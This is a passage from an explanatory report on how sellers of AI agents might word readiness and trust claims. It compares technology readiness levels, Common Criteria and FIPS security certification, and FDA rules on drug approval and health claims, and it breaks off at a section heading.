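The seller's advertising lowers the agent's level again, to 3. Vasquez and colleagues rate a system at the breadth given in its description, and the seller offers this agent to "any business". Outside clothes shops, the seller has only run it on a public benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and benchmark results support level 3.

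The seller could get back to level 5 without another test by changing "any business" to "clothes shops". It would need new evidence to go higher. A trial with real payments in a few shops would support level 7, and passing the full set of tests on the finished version would support level 8. For level 9, the agent would have to keep working in those shops while the seller monitored its errors.

### "Beta", "generally available" and "production-ready"

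Software companies have their own words for maturity. A "preview" or "beta" product is usually unfinished and often comes without the seller's normal promises about support and reliability. A "generally available" product is usually one that any customer can buy on the seller's ordinary terms. Each company decides what its labels mean, and a label is usually a better guide to the terms of sale than to how the product was tested.

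Vasquez and colleagues give a beta programme as an example of level 7, if a prototype is working in real use. "Generally available" has no obvious place on the scale, because a company can open a product to everyone before or after completing its tests. In the trial on theses, one AI assessor proposed level 7 for a student's model because the public could reach it online. Vasquez and colleagues considered this debatable, since a public address is not a trial with real users. An unrelated cap reduced the final rating to 4.

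"Production-ready" is vaguer still. In software, production means real use, so the phrase could describe a prototype that has worked for some customers (level 7), a finished product that has passed its tests (level 8) or one with a long record (level 9). A seller might also use it after a good demonstration (level 6). In defence, even "mature" means less than a buyer might expect. GAO considers a technology mature enough to build into a larger system at about level 7, when much of the work on that system may still lie ahead. Héder reports that a chief scientist at Boeing concluded in 2008 that most projects reach level 6 before committing 10% of their total funds. The proportion for software may be quite different, but an impressive prototype of an agent can also be far from a dependable product.

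The phrase also leaves out whose production environment the seller means. An agent ready for a shop with 20 refunds a day may not be ready for one with 20,000, or for one that sells in another language. A buyer would need to know the agent's version and settings, the volume of work, the error rate the seller considers acceptable, and who decided that the agent had met it. Some of this could become standard. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) proposes nine levels for "production grade" prompts (the written instructions given to a language model), with minimum scores so that strength in one area can't hide a weakness in another.

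A seller could already replace "production-ready" with something like "Version 4.2 has paid refunds in 40 clothes shops since March 2026, and we check its errors every day." A shop owner could ask some of those shops about it.

### Readiness and safety

That sentence still doesn't give the number of errors the daily checks find. An agent that gets one refund in fifty wrong could run for years in shops that accept the cost, and might reach level 9. GAO states that a readiness assessment does not measure a project's level of risk. The assessment can show gaps in the evidence, but someone has to work out separately how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do.

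*Adapting the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Framework to Automated Vehicle Development* (2025) pairs the nine readiness levels with a separate safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. A company selling an AI agent that issues refunds could do the same on a smaller scale by publishing the agent's readiness level alongside its rate of wrong refunds and the largest sum it can pay without approval.

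## What does a security certificate let a seller say?

A readiness level ranks a product's maturity without specifying what the product is supposed to do. Security certifiers require the seller to write down its claims before anyone tests them. Their main international standard, Common Criteria, covers IT products such as firewalls, smartcards and operating systems. According to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), an analysis by a former evaluator, more than thirty countries recognise the certificates, and an evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

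### From the seller's claims to the certificate

The seller begins by writing a security target, which lists the security functions the seller claims for the product, specifies which parts of the product the claims cover, and states assumptions about how customers will use it. Evaluators test the claims about those parts and take the assumptions as given.

These choices can greatly narrow the evaluation. If the seller of the refund agent drew the boundary around the login page and the activity log, the product could earn a certificate without anyone testing whether a customer can talk the agent into paying a false claim. The seller can also assign a function, such as checking passwords, to the customer's own systems, and Patel warns that enough of these assignments "hollow the evaluation out". The report on one certified network camera assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious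 device to its local network. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) infer in *sec-certs* that evaluators probably never tested the camera's network interface.

The seller then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. Its evaluators follow the seller's manual to set the product up exactly as the security target describes, then test each claim. They might find, for example, that the target lists twelve encryption options but the device offers only nine. They also search public sources for known vulnerabilities and try to exploit any that might apply.

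Finally, a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate for one version of the product in one configuration. The authority publishes the security target and a short certification report, but the laboratory's full technical report stays confidential. Patel points out that a product can earn a certificate even if nobody examined its most-used features. A buyer can find this out from the security target, though few buyers read it.

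### What the seven levels measure

Common Criteria grades the depth of an evaluation on seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). The names below come from the standard's current edition, Common Criteria (2022). A "basic" attacker has limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge.

| Level | Official name | Main addition at this level | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
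| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests that the product works as documented | Basic, using published flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail and analysis of part of the implementation | Enhanced-basic |
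| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal design proofs and a complete recheck of the developer's tests | High |

A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that evaluators checked the seller's claims more thoroughly, but the seller may have claimed very little. If one refund agent reaches EAL5 for the single claim that staff must log in, and another reaches EAL2 for claims that also cover refund limits and approvals, the EAL5 agent could be much easier to defraud.

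The names can also mislead anyone who knows accounting terms. "Reviewed" first appears at EAL4, one level above "tested and checked", but an accountant's review is weaker than an audit.

Sellers can add a plus sign to a product's level when it meets requirements beyond that level. "EAL4+" may mean only that evaluators also looked at the seller's procedure for fixing reported flaws. A reader's comment under TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a security company that called its EAL4+ certificate "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings". The plus sign alone can't support that claim, because it doesn't show which extra requirements the product met.

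### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, which it "heavily touted", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a researcher on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the certificate confirmed what security experts had been saying for years, that the security of Windows was "hopelessly inadequate".

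The argument rests mainly on the requirements Microsoft had chosen. Evaluators tested Windows against the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), a ready-made set of requirements for operating systems. CAPP assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only accidental or casual attempts to get past the system's security, expressly excluding determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. Shapiro translated this to mean that users should not connect the computer to the internet, run email, or install software from a developer they can't trust completely.

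That translation is a little too strict, because CAPP allowed networks if every part worked under the same constraints and management. But an office connected to the internet would hardly have met that condition. EAL4 therefore meant that evaluators had checked fairly thoroughly that Windows was secure enough for people who weren't trying to attack it.

Shapiro compares this to a buyer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A seller could write a program that very reliably paints it red and have that certified at EAL4. The essay recommends writing the Windows result as "CAPP/EAL4", so that the level never appears without the requirements. Most buyers wouldn't have known what CAPP was, but they would have known there was something to look up.

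Shapiro's criticism of EAL4 itself is weaker. Shapiro claims that EAL4 evaluators need not examine the software at all, and likens them to auditors who check that a company's paperwork exists but not whether the numbers are right. Under the current definition, EAL4 evaluators must analyse part of the implementation, run their own tests and look for vulnerabilities. Shapiro was also working on a competing research system, EROS, which was expected to reach EAL7. But Shapiro is fair to Microsoft in acknowledging that CAPP was the most complete profile then available for operating systems, and that commercial systems based on Unix were no better.

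A blogger's reply, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), grants that Shapiro "gets the general idea" and complains that people often overstate what an EAL reveals about security. Shapiro had made a similar point in a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), which blamed part of the problem on "grade inflation" by the people who wrote the standards. In Shapiro's account, they worried that buyers and sellers would think assurance impossibly difficult, so they described the levels a little too generously. Anyone who writes a claim ladder for AI agents will probably feel the same pressure, since sellers won't volunteer for a scheme whose lower levels sound like failures.

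### Why the United States gave up the levels

NIAP, the body that runs Common Criteria evaluations in the United States, stopped accepting evaluations based on EALs in 2013, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. Products at the same level could have quite different security functions, so buyers struggled to compare them. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* adds that sellers typically drew a narrow evaluation boundary to finish faster, then advertised the high level without mentioning the boundary. Both accounts come from companies that sell technology products, but they fit what happened with Windows.

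NIAP now evaluates products against protection profiles, each of which covers one type of product, such as network devices. Sellers, laboratories and government experts help write these profiles. A seller must claim exactly what the profile requires, and the test steps are public. Two certified firewalls have therefore passed the same tests. In a brochure, NIAP (2023) promotes this approach to government agencies as a way to buy commercial products without retesting them.

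According to *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, an explanation by the testing laboratory atsec, a rule from February 2025 also requires the profile to cover the product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". Under a similar rule for AI agents, a company that markets an agent for paying refunds couldn't get a certificate for its login page alone. The rule is a particularly good model for anyone designing trust claims because the seller's own advertising determines the minimum scope of the evaluation.

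These profiles also have drawbacks for buyers. Evaluations generally consider only a basic attacker, so a seller who wants to show that its product can resist a stronger one has to pay for separate tests. Evaluators also test requirements one at a time, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact. Each type of product also needs its own profile. Patel considers writing one for machine-learning components an unsolved problem, because nobody can list a model's behaviours the way a profile lists encryption options.

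### What a patch does to a certificate

When the seller of a certified product releases a security patch, customers must choose between installing it, which takes them off the certified version, and keeping a product with a known vulnerability. The seller can ask the national authority to extend the certificate to a slightly changed version through a maintenance update. According to Patel, however, the certification scheme handles these updates more slowly than sellers release patches in response to exploits.

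Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a vulnerability was found after certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Another apparently left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Several updates dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the boundary and gave the reasons only in an unpublished report.

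A customer can also leave the certified configuration without installing a patch, such as by enabling an old encryption setting for one client and forgetting to disable it. Patel recommends giving products a command that reports whether they are still in their certified configuration, and some sellers already provide one. AI agents change much more often than firewalls, so they would need a similar check even more.

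### Three other designs

The table compares Common Criteria with schemes for encryption, for IT products in the European Union and for connected devices in Singapore.

| Scheme | Who tests | Wording or mark | How long it lasts | Effect of a security patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Accredited laboratory | "Certified", with an EAL or a protection profile | Normally five years on the international list | The patched version needs a maintenance update or a new evaluation |
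| FIPS 140-3 | Accredited laboratory | "Validated" or "Inside", with a certificate number | Five years, or two for interim validations | A laboratory rechecks the module; the old version usually loses its validation |
| EUCC | Accredited laboratory | EU mark with "substantial" or "high" | Normally up to five years | The seller must assess the flaw and can use a patch process that evaluators have approved |
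| Singapore's label | The seller declares levels 1 and 2; a laboratory also tests levels 3 and 4 | A label showing one to four levels | While the seller provides security updates, up to three years | Updates are a condition of keeping the label |

FIPS 140-3 is the North American standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. It has four security levels. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results and issue the certificates.

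NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* lets a seller put "FIPS 140-3 validated" beside the logo only if the product is itself a validated module. If the product only contains one, the phrase is "FIPS 140-3 Inside". Both phrases require the certificate number. The distinction matters because nobody has checked whether the larger product uses the module correctly, so the product can still be insecure.

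"Compliant" is a much weaker claim than "validated". According to NIST, a seller who calls a product "compliant" believes that it meets the standard but has not had it validated. An ordinary buyer would probably take the two terms as synonyms. That mistake would be serious for a US federal agency, because NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected.

The certificate number may be the most useful part of the claim. A buyer can look it up on a public list and see which version the laboratory tested and in what environment. NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter that identifies the validated module, and to check it against the list. If a company uses the logo without permission, NIST asks the company to stop and can then refer the matter to NIST's lawyers.

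However, sellers may still call a module "validated" after its old certificate moves to a historical list. NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to that list after 21 September 2026. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise "FIPS 140-2 validated" today for a module that agencies should no longer choose for a new system. But a seller may not use a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance.

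NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (May 2025) offers several routes for validating a patched module, depending on what has changed. A module can go through a shorter revalidation if less than 30% of its security features have changed. A faster route covers fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities, provided the seller changes nothing unrelated. Customers who need a validated module still have to wait for the laboratory before they can use the fixed version. Once that version passes, they can use it and still have a certified module, and the old version normally loses its validation.

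The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 grades certificates by the attacks a product should withstand. "Basic" covers known, simple risks, "substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers sophisticated attackers with significant resources. Sellers may assess their own products only at the basic level, and only if the certification scheme allows it.

EUCC, the first scheme under the Act, applies Common Criteria across the EU and uses only the upper two levels, so it has no self-assessment. National authorities supervise it and keep tighter control over certificates at the "high" level. Evaluators can approve a seller's patching process in advance, which lets the seller issue an urgent fix before the evaluators finish checking the new version. Patel notes that these newer arrangements still tie the certificate to a named version, which suits a firewall better than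 an online service that changes every day.

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Act, as reported in Pingen's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission wants simpler procedures for developing schemes. Under the proposal, certificates could also create a presumption that a product complies with other EU laws, according to the industry group DIGITALEUROPE's *Cybersecurity Act review* (2026), which would make them much more valuable to sellers. In June, the European Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). The 2019 Act stays in force until a replacement takes effect.

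Singapore's Cyber Security Agency designed its label for shoppers buying products such as smart cameras and home routers. At level 1, the seller declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as not giving every unit the same default password. Level 2 adds a declaration about secure development. At level 3, a laboratory also analyses the device's software for known weaknesses, and at level 4 the laboratory's testers try to break in.

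Of the four schemes, this one is most like the claim ladder an AI agent would need, because it puts self-declarations and independent tests on one scale. A shopper who doesn't know the rules could easily assume that someone independent had tested a level 2 camera. But the label handles patches better than the older schemes do, because a seller keeps it by continuing to update the device.

### Do certified products have fewer vulnerabilities?

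The best data come from sec-certs, a project Janovsky and colleagues built to read Common Criteria documents automatically. They collected records for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched the products to the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of security flaws. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%.

That figure is almost certainly too low. The software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and 362 is about half of those. But half is probably too high for certified products in general, because products often enter the database only after somebody finds a flaw in them. The true share could be almost anywhere between that figure and half.

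About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date, so evaluators could not have found them in a public list, though they might have discovered some themselves. The other 41% were already public. The most common types of flaw, such as buffer overflows (in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it), were similar to those in open-source software.

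Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products at higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the higher the level, the lower the other measure) to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship. The correlation between the EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, effectively zero. The correlation between the EAL and average severity was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. Some individual requirements had slightly stronger correlations, such as −0.34 between the depth of the evaluators' vulnerability analysis and severity.

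These correlations can't show that deeper evaluation made the products safer. Companies that pay for a high level may simply be more careful, or may make simpler products. Popular products also attract more researchers, who find more flaws in them. The software gets about one match in ten wrong, and it counts vulnerabilities even in parts of the product that evaluators didn't examine. The analysis also leaves out smartcards, one of the main types of certified product, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database.

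The study has no comparison group of similar products without certificates, so it can't show whether certified products are more secure, which matters most to a buyer choosing between a certified product and an uncertified one. It gives buyers some reason to hope that products certified at a higher level have less severe flaws, but no reason to expect them to have fewer.

Some high-level certificates have also failed badly. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys, which affected Estonia's electronic identity cards. Laboratories had evaluated such chips for resistance to highly skilled attackers. A cheaper attack defeated a certified terminal for entering card PINs. Patel recounts that researchers cut a small hole in its case and used a paperclip to tap an internal communication line.

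Certificates often name the certified components inside a product. After the ROCA flaw was disclosed, these references proved useful because sec-certs could use them to connect 16 certificates linked directly to the flaw with 119 others whose products might contain the same faulty code.

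## How do drug and food rules match words to evidence?

The seller of a certified firewall chooses which claims the evaluators will test. A US drug company also proposes its own claims, but it normally can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that the evidence supports them. Food companies work under looser rules. For a few years, the FDA graded the evidence behind their health claims from A to D and gave each grade its own wording. That system is about as close as any regulator has come to a claim ladder for shoppers.

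### Approval for a named use

The FDA approves a drug for an indication, which names the condition the drug treats and the patients it is for. For example, it approved Hemady for adults with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in combination with other myeloma drugs, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Hemady's active ingredient, dexamethasone, is an old steroid that doctors use for dozens of conditions, but Hemady's indication covers only myeloma. The labelling, which the FDA reviews before approval, also gives the dose.

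To get a drug approved for a particular use, called an indication, a company needs what the law calls substantial evidence. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) quotes the legal definition, which requires that qualified experts be able to conclude, from adequate and well-controlled investigations, that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use in its labelling. The wording of the label therefore has to match the evidence. For example, a company that has tested a drug only on adults lacks the evidence to label it "for all patients".

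A well-controlled trial usually compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't. Some people recover without treatment, some feel better after taking any pill, and doctors who hope for an improvement are more likely to see one. The comparison separates these influences from the drug's effect. Figures in advertisements for AI agents often lack such a comparison. Intercom's 67% resolution rate for Fin, for example, doesn't show how many of the customers whose questions were resolved would have found the answer without the agent.

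To approve a drug, the FDA needs proof that it works and must also decide that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. It may ask for a larger and more certain benefit when the risks are greater. A side effect that is acceptable in a drug for a deadly cancer could rule out a drug for headaches.

The amount of testing behind the word "approved" has also changed over time. The FDA long expected two main trials for most drugs. In February 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who led its centre for biological products, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that the law has not required two trials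 since 1997, and the FDA had already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases after a single trial, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Still, two drugs for the same common disease can now be "approved" after quite different amounts of testing. Anyone who runs a claim ladder for AI agents will also want to revise its requirements, and should then add an edition number or date to the wording.

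### Accelerated approval

A trial that measures whether patients live longer can take many years. Researchers sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because they expect it to predict a benefit that patients would notice. For serious conditions, the FDA can grant accelerated approval when a drug improves a surrogate, or an early clinical result, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails.

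Labels for cancer drugs with accelerated approval normally disclose that status, along with the early measure behind the approval and a warning that continued approval may depend on later trials. An advertisement that describes such a drug only as "FDA-approved" does not distinguish it from one with regular approval.

The FDA can be slow to withdraw an approval. In 2011, it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. A larger trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit, published in 2019, found none. Makena remained "FDA-approved" for more than three years afterward, until the FDA withdrew the approval in 2023.

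Sellers of AI agents rely heavily on surrogate measures. A benchmark score or resolution rate may predict whether an agent will pay the right refunds, but neither measures that directly. A scheme that accepted such evidence for a provisional claim would need a deadline for better evidence and someone willing to enforce it.

### Labels and advertisements

Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses outside its indication, but the company generally can't promote those uses. Promotion that describes a drug's benefits must also present its risks. In February 2025, the FDA objected to a panel at an exhibition booth that promoted Hemady's effectiveness without communicating its risks.

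An accurate status word such as "approved" does not protect the rest of an advertisement. Lucemyra is approved for the symptoms of opioid withdrawal, and its website advertised it as the only "FDA-approved, non-opioid" medicine for that purpose. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) reports that in March the FDA cited this line in a letter to the company, BioCorRx, alleging that the home page made false or misleading representations about the drug.

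### Approved, cleared, authorised and registered

The FDA's other status words reflect different kinds of evidence, and sometimes none. Its consumer page *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* explains most of them.

| Status | Typical product | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (drug) | A new cancer drug | Substantial evidence that it works for the stated use, with benefits that outweigh the risks |
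| Approved (device) | A mechanical heart valve | Valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended uses |
| Cleared | Dialysis equipment | Substantial equivalence to a device already lawfully on sale |
| Authorised for emergency use | A test for a new virus | Evidence that the product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, when no adequate approved alternative is available |
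| Registered | Any device from a registered factory | None about the product; the company has only given the FDA details of its premises and devices |

It is easy to overestimate what "cleared" means, because the older device in the comparison may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older one. A cleared device can therefore be several steps away from any clinical trial. The seller of an AI agent could similarly argue that each new version differs only slightly from the last, and after ten versions a buyer might learn very little from the original test.

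"Authorised" has more than one meaning even within the FDA. The agency uses the word for emergency authorisations, for some new types of low- to moderate-risk device, and for new tobacco products, which it emphasises are not safe. A shopper who knows what the word means for a virus test would be wrong to assume it means the same for a cigarette.

"FDA certified" is a real status for clinics that perform mammograms, but not for medical devices. Some device sellers display official-looking "FDA registration certificates" with the agency's logo. The FDA does not issue these certificates to device companies, and it treats using one to imply approval as illegal misbranding.

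Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, any representation that "creates an impression of official approval" because a company has registered is misleading. A parallel rule, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, covers devices that the FDA has cleared. A company can therefore break the law without writing "approved" if its wording or certificate implies approval. A comparable rule for AI agents could cover "audit-ready" as well as "audited".

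Congress once barred companies from mentioning FDA approval in a device's labelling or advertising, even when the device had it. The rule protected buyers from exaggeration by withholding a fact they could have used. Congress repealed it in 1997, according to the FDA's *Labeling Requirements Misbranding*.

Buyers can look up approved and cleared devices in a public FDA database, much as they can look up the certificate number of a validated encryption module.

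### Health claims and scientific agreement

A health claim links a food or an ingredient to a disease. Until the mid-1980s, the FDA treated a food as a drug if a company claimed it could prevent a disease. Food companies then began making such claims anyway, and in 1990 Congress allowed a health claim on a food if the FDA found "significant scientific agreement" among qualified experts that the evidence supported it. The FDA adopted the same standard for dietary supplements.

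The FDA's *Evidence-Based Review System for the Scientific Evaluation of Health Claims* (2009) treats significant scientific agreement as close to consensus but short of unanimity. New research should be unlikely to reverse the conclusion. The evidence must be public, usually in peer-reviewed journals, because experts can't agree about studies they haven't seen. Most developers in the AI Agent Index would fail that condition because they publish no internal safety results.

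In the 1990s, a claim that fell short of the standard could not appear on a label, however good its evidence. The FDA refused four such claims from Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who sold supplements: that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers, that fibre may reduce the risk of colorectal cancer, that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease, and that 0.8 mg of folic acid in a supplement prevents certain birth defects more effectively than a lower amount in food.

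The FDA had a sensible reason for refusing the claims about vitamins, fibre and omega-3. The studies had examined people who ate foods containing these substances, and something else in the foods might have produced the benefit. Pearson and Shaw suggested printing the claims with a warning that the evidence was inconclusive, but the FDA declined to consider the suggestion.

### Pearson v. Shalala

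In *Pearson v. Shalala* (January 1999, available on FindLaw), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the FDA under the First Amendment, which gives truthful advertising some protection. The government may ban advertising that is inherently misleading. To restrict advertising that is only potentially misleading, it needs a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances that interest and reasonably fits it.

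The FDA first argued that health claims without significant scientific agreement were inherently misleading. The judges called this "almost frivolous" and said it was like assuming shoppers buy supplements under hypnosis. They gave more weight to the argument that shoppers can't easily check such claims and might assume the government had approved them. They accepted that preventing consumer fraud was a substantial interest and that a ban would advance that interest.

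The court rejected the ban because it did not fit the government's goals closely enough. It held that the government should prefer disclosure to suppression unless it can show that disclosure wouldn't work. The FDA could have required a prominent statement that the evidence was inconclusive, or that "The FDA does not approve this claim." The agency had predicted that claims of varying reliability would confuse consumers, but had offered no evidence.

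Under the ruling, the FDA could still ban a claim when the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it, or when the claim rested on only one or two old studies. The agency could also try to prove that disclaimers confuse people, though the judges doubted it would succeed. They added that drugs appeared to be "in an entirely different category" because the potential harm is presumably much greater.

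The court also ordered the FDA to explain what "significant scientific agreement" meant. The agency had been rejecting claims under that standard without ever defining it, so companies couldn't tell what evidence would satisfy it. In practice, anyone who publishes a claim ladder also has to define its terms, because sellers can't collect the right evidence for a term like "thoroughly tested" until they know what it means.

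The decision is weakest on harm. The judges stressed that the government had not claimed the supplements were dangerous. When the government sought a rehearing, saying the court had misunderstood its concern for safety, the D.C. Circuit (1999) replied that it had only described the case the government had made. Yet published trials had already found that supplements of one antioxidant, beta-carotene, *increased* lung cancer among smokers and people exposed to asbestos, even though earlier studies had linked fruit and vegetables rich in beta-carotene to less lung cancer. A smoker who read that the evidence for antioxidants was "inconclusive" would probably have concluded that the pills might help and could do no harm. The court did say that labels could disclose known adverse effects, but that works only if somebody has looked for them.

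For AI agents, the decision mainly limits what an American government agency could do. If an agency banned "production-ready" from advertisements, a court might ask why requiring a sentence that disclosed the evidence wouldn't have been enough. The agency would have a stronger case against a seller who wrote "audited" when no audit had taken place, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. A private certification body has more freedom, since the First Amendment restricts governments and the body can refuse to license its mark.

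### The grades

After the ruling, the FDA had to deal with what became known as qualified health claims, which had some evidence but not enough for scientific agreement. In 2001, a district court instructed the agency to write "short, succinct, and accurate" disclaimers for a claim that Pearson and others still wanted to make, according to an FDA letter to their lawyer. In July 2003, the agency published a general system with four levels.

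Reviewers first rated each study's design, giving more credit to designs that reduce bias, and then rated its quality. Next they considered whether there were enough studies, whether the results agreed, and whether the benefit was large enough to matter to people eating normal amounts. They then used all of these judgments to assign a rank. The table shows the evidence for each rank, from the FDA (2003), alongside the wording from the companion document, the FDA's *Interim Procedures for Qualified Health Claims* (2003).

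| Grade | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Significant scientific agreement, with little chance that new data will overturn it | The claim, with no qualification |
| B | Promising but not definitive; good or moderate studies of enough people | The claim, with a statement that supporting evidence exists but "is not conclusive" |
| C | Low confidence; mostly moderate or poor studies of too few people | "Some scientific evidence suggests", with a statement that the FDA finds the evidence limited and not conclusive |
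| D | Extremely low confidence; at least some credible evidence and no strong evidence against the claim | "Very limited and preliminary scientific research suggests", with the FDA's conclusion that there is little supporting evidence |

The claim that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, was given grade A, for example. A claim with evidence too weak for grade D could not appear.

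The FDA described scientists' comfort with grade B claims as "moderate/good." It admitted that this might seem ungenerous, but many links between diet and disease had once had evidence of this strength, and a good number had not held up. Designers of a graded vocabulary for AI agents could likewise decide how much confidence each grade deserves by checking how often agents with that kind of evidence later failed in use.

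The boundary between C and D was much less clear. Both grades rested mostly on moderate or poor studies of too few people. They differed largely in phrases such as "low" and "very low" confidence, so two careful reviewers could easily have disagreed about a claim's grade. Accountants would have trouble accepting those criteria because they expect different examiners to reach similar answers.

A qualified claim also has weaker legal status. The FDA issues a regulation to authorise a claim with significant scientific agreement, but for a qualified claim it only tells the applicant by letter that it intends not to object to particular wording. The 2003 procedures gave the public 60 days to comment on each application and the FDA 270 days to answer. The agency planned to post its letters online, where anyone could read the reasons for the wording.

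### What happened to the grades

The FDA (2009) withdrew the ranking system in January 2009, calling it obsolete. The guidance that replaced it kept most of the method for reviewing studies but left out the ranks. Experiments on such labels had given the FDA good reason to hesitate, and it said in a footnote that it would return to the subject after researchers finished studying how consumers understood various ranking systems.

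Companies were also losing interest. van Laack wrote in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for the Scientific Evaluation of Health Claims* (2009) that the agency now expected an intervention study, in which researchers give people the substance and measure what happens. These studies are expensive and applications seldom succeeded, so companies submitted very few.

The FDA still uses graded wording for health claims, though it has dropped the grades themselves. In March 2024, it said it would not object to a claim that eating at least two cups of yogurt a week may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, as long as the label qualified the claim. One permitted version, quoted in Phillips Lytle's *FDA Will Not Object to Qualified Health Claims for Yogurt* (2024), says there is "limited information supporting this claim". Shoppers can see that the evidence is limited, but they have no scale for judging how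 limited it is. The FDA's *Qualified Health Claims* lists many other permitted claims, including ones about green tea, macadamia nuts and ground peanuts.

Courts have also limited how far the FDA may qualify a claim. In a later case, the agency had replaced two claims with language closer to a disclaimer. According to Midpage's summary of the decision, *Alliance for Natural Health US*, the court held that a disclaimer should accompany the seller's claim, not replace it, and sent the wording back to the FDA.

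### The way around the grades

A company that doesn't want "little scientific evidence" on its package can instead make a structure/function claim, which describes how a food or ingredient affects the body without mentioning a disease. "Calcium builds strong bones" is the FDA's example. The agency doesn't approve these claims before they appear, though they must be truthful and not misleading.

A company that makes such a claim on a supplement must notify the FDA and print a disclaimer that begins, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." It must add that the company isn't offering the product as a way to detect, prevent or treat disease. Companies that sell conventional foods don't have to send the notice or print the disclaimer. In December 2025, the FDA told the industry that it would stop insisting on the disclaimer on every label panel that carries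 such a claim, but it still required the disclaimer somewhere on the label, with a link to each claim.

This arrangement rewards companies for switching to claims that no regulator reviews in advance. "Calcium builds strong bones" is such a claim, yet it sounds more certain than "Some scientific evidence suggests". Similarly, if a scheme for AI agents required evidence only for "safe" and "audited", sellers could switch to "battle-tested" or "enterprise-ready" and sound just as confident. The scheme would need a rule about the impression wording creates, like the one for registered devices, or at least a plain disclaimer for claims that nobody has checked.

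### Prior authorisation in the European Union

European Union law takes the approach that the American court rejected. Under a 2006 regulation, companies may not make a health claim about food until the European Commission has authorised it. The European Food Safety Authority first assesses whether the evidence establishes cause and effect. The Commission then decides, and adds authorised claims to a public list with their wording and conditions. The rule also covers most of what Americans call structure/function claims. "Calcium is needed for the maintenance of normal bones" is on the list, but only foods that contain enough calcium may carry the claim.

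The system has no equivalent of grade C. If the evidence is only suggestive, the company must leave the claim off the package, so shoppers have fewer doubtful statements to interpret but also learn nothing about promising research. The system has also been slow. Companies and national authorities submitted about 44,000 claims, which officials condensed to about 4,600. The first general list, in 2012, contained 222. In 2010 the Commission suspended work on roughly 2,000 claims about plant ingredients, and sellers kept using many of them under transitional rules. A similar queue would be worse for AI agents, because many versions would be obsolete before anyone reviewed them.

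### Evidence for one use, and a product that changes

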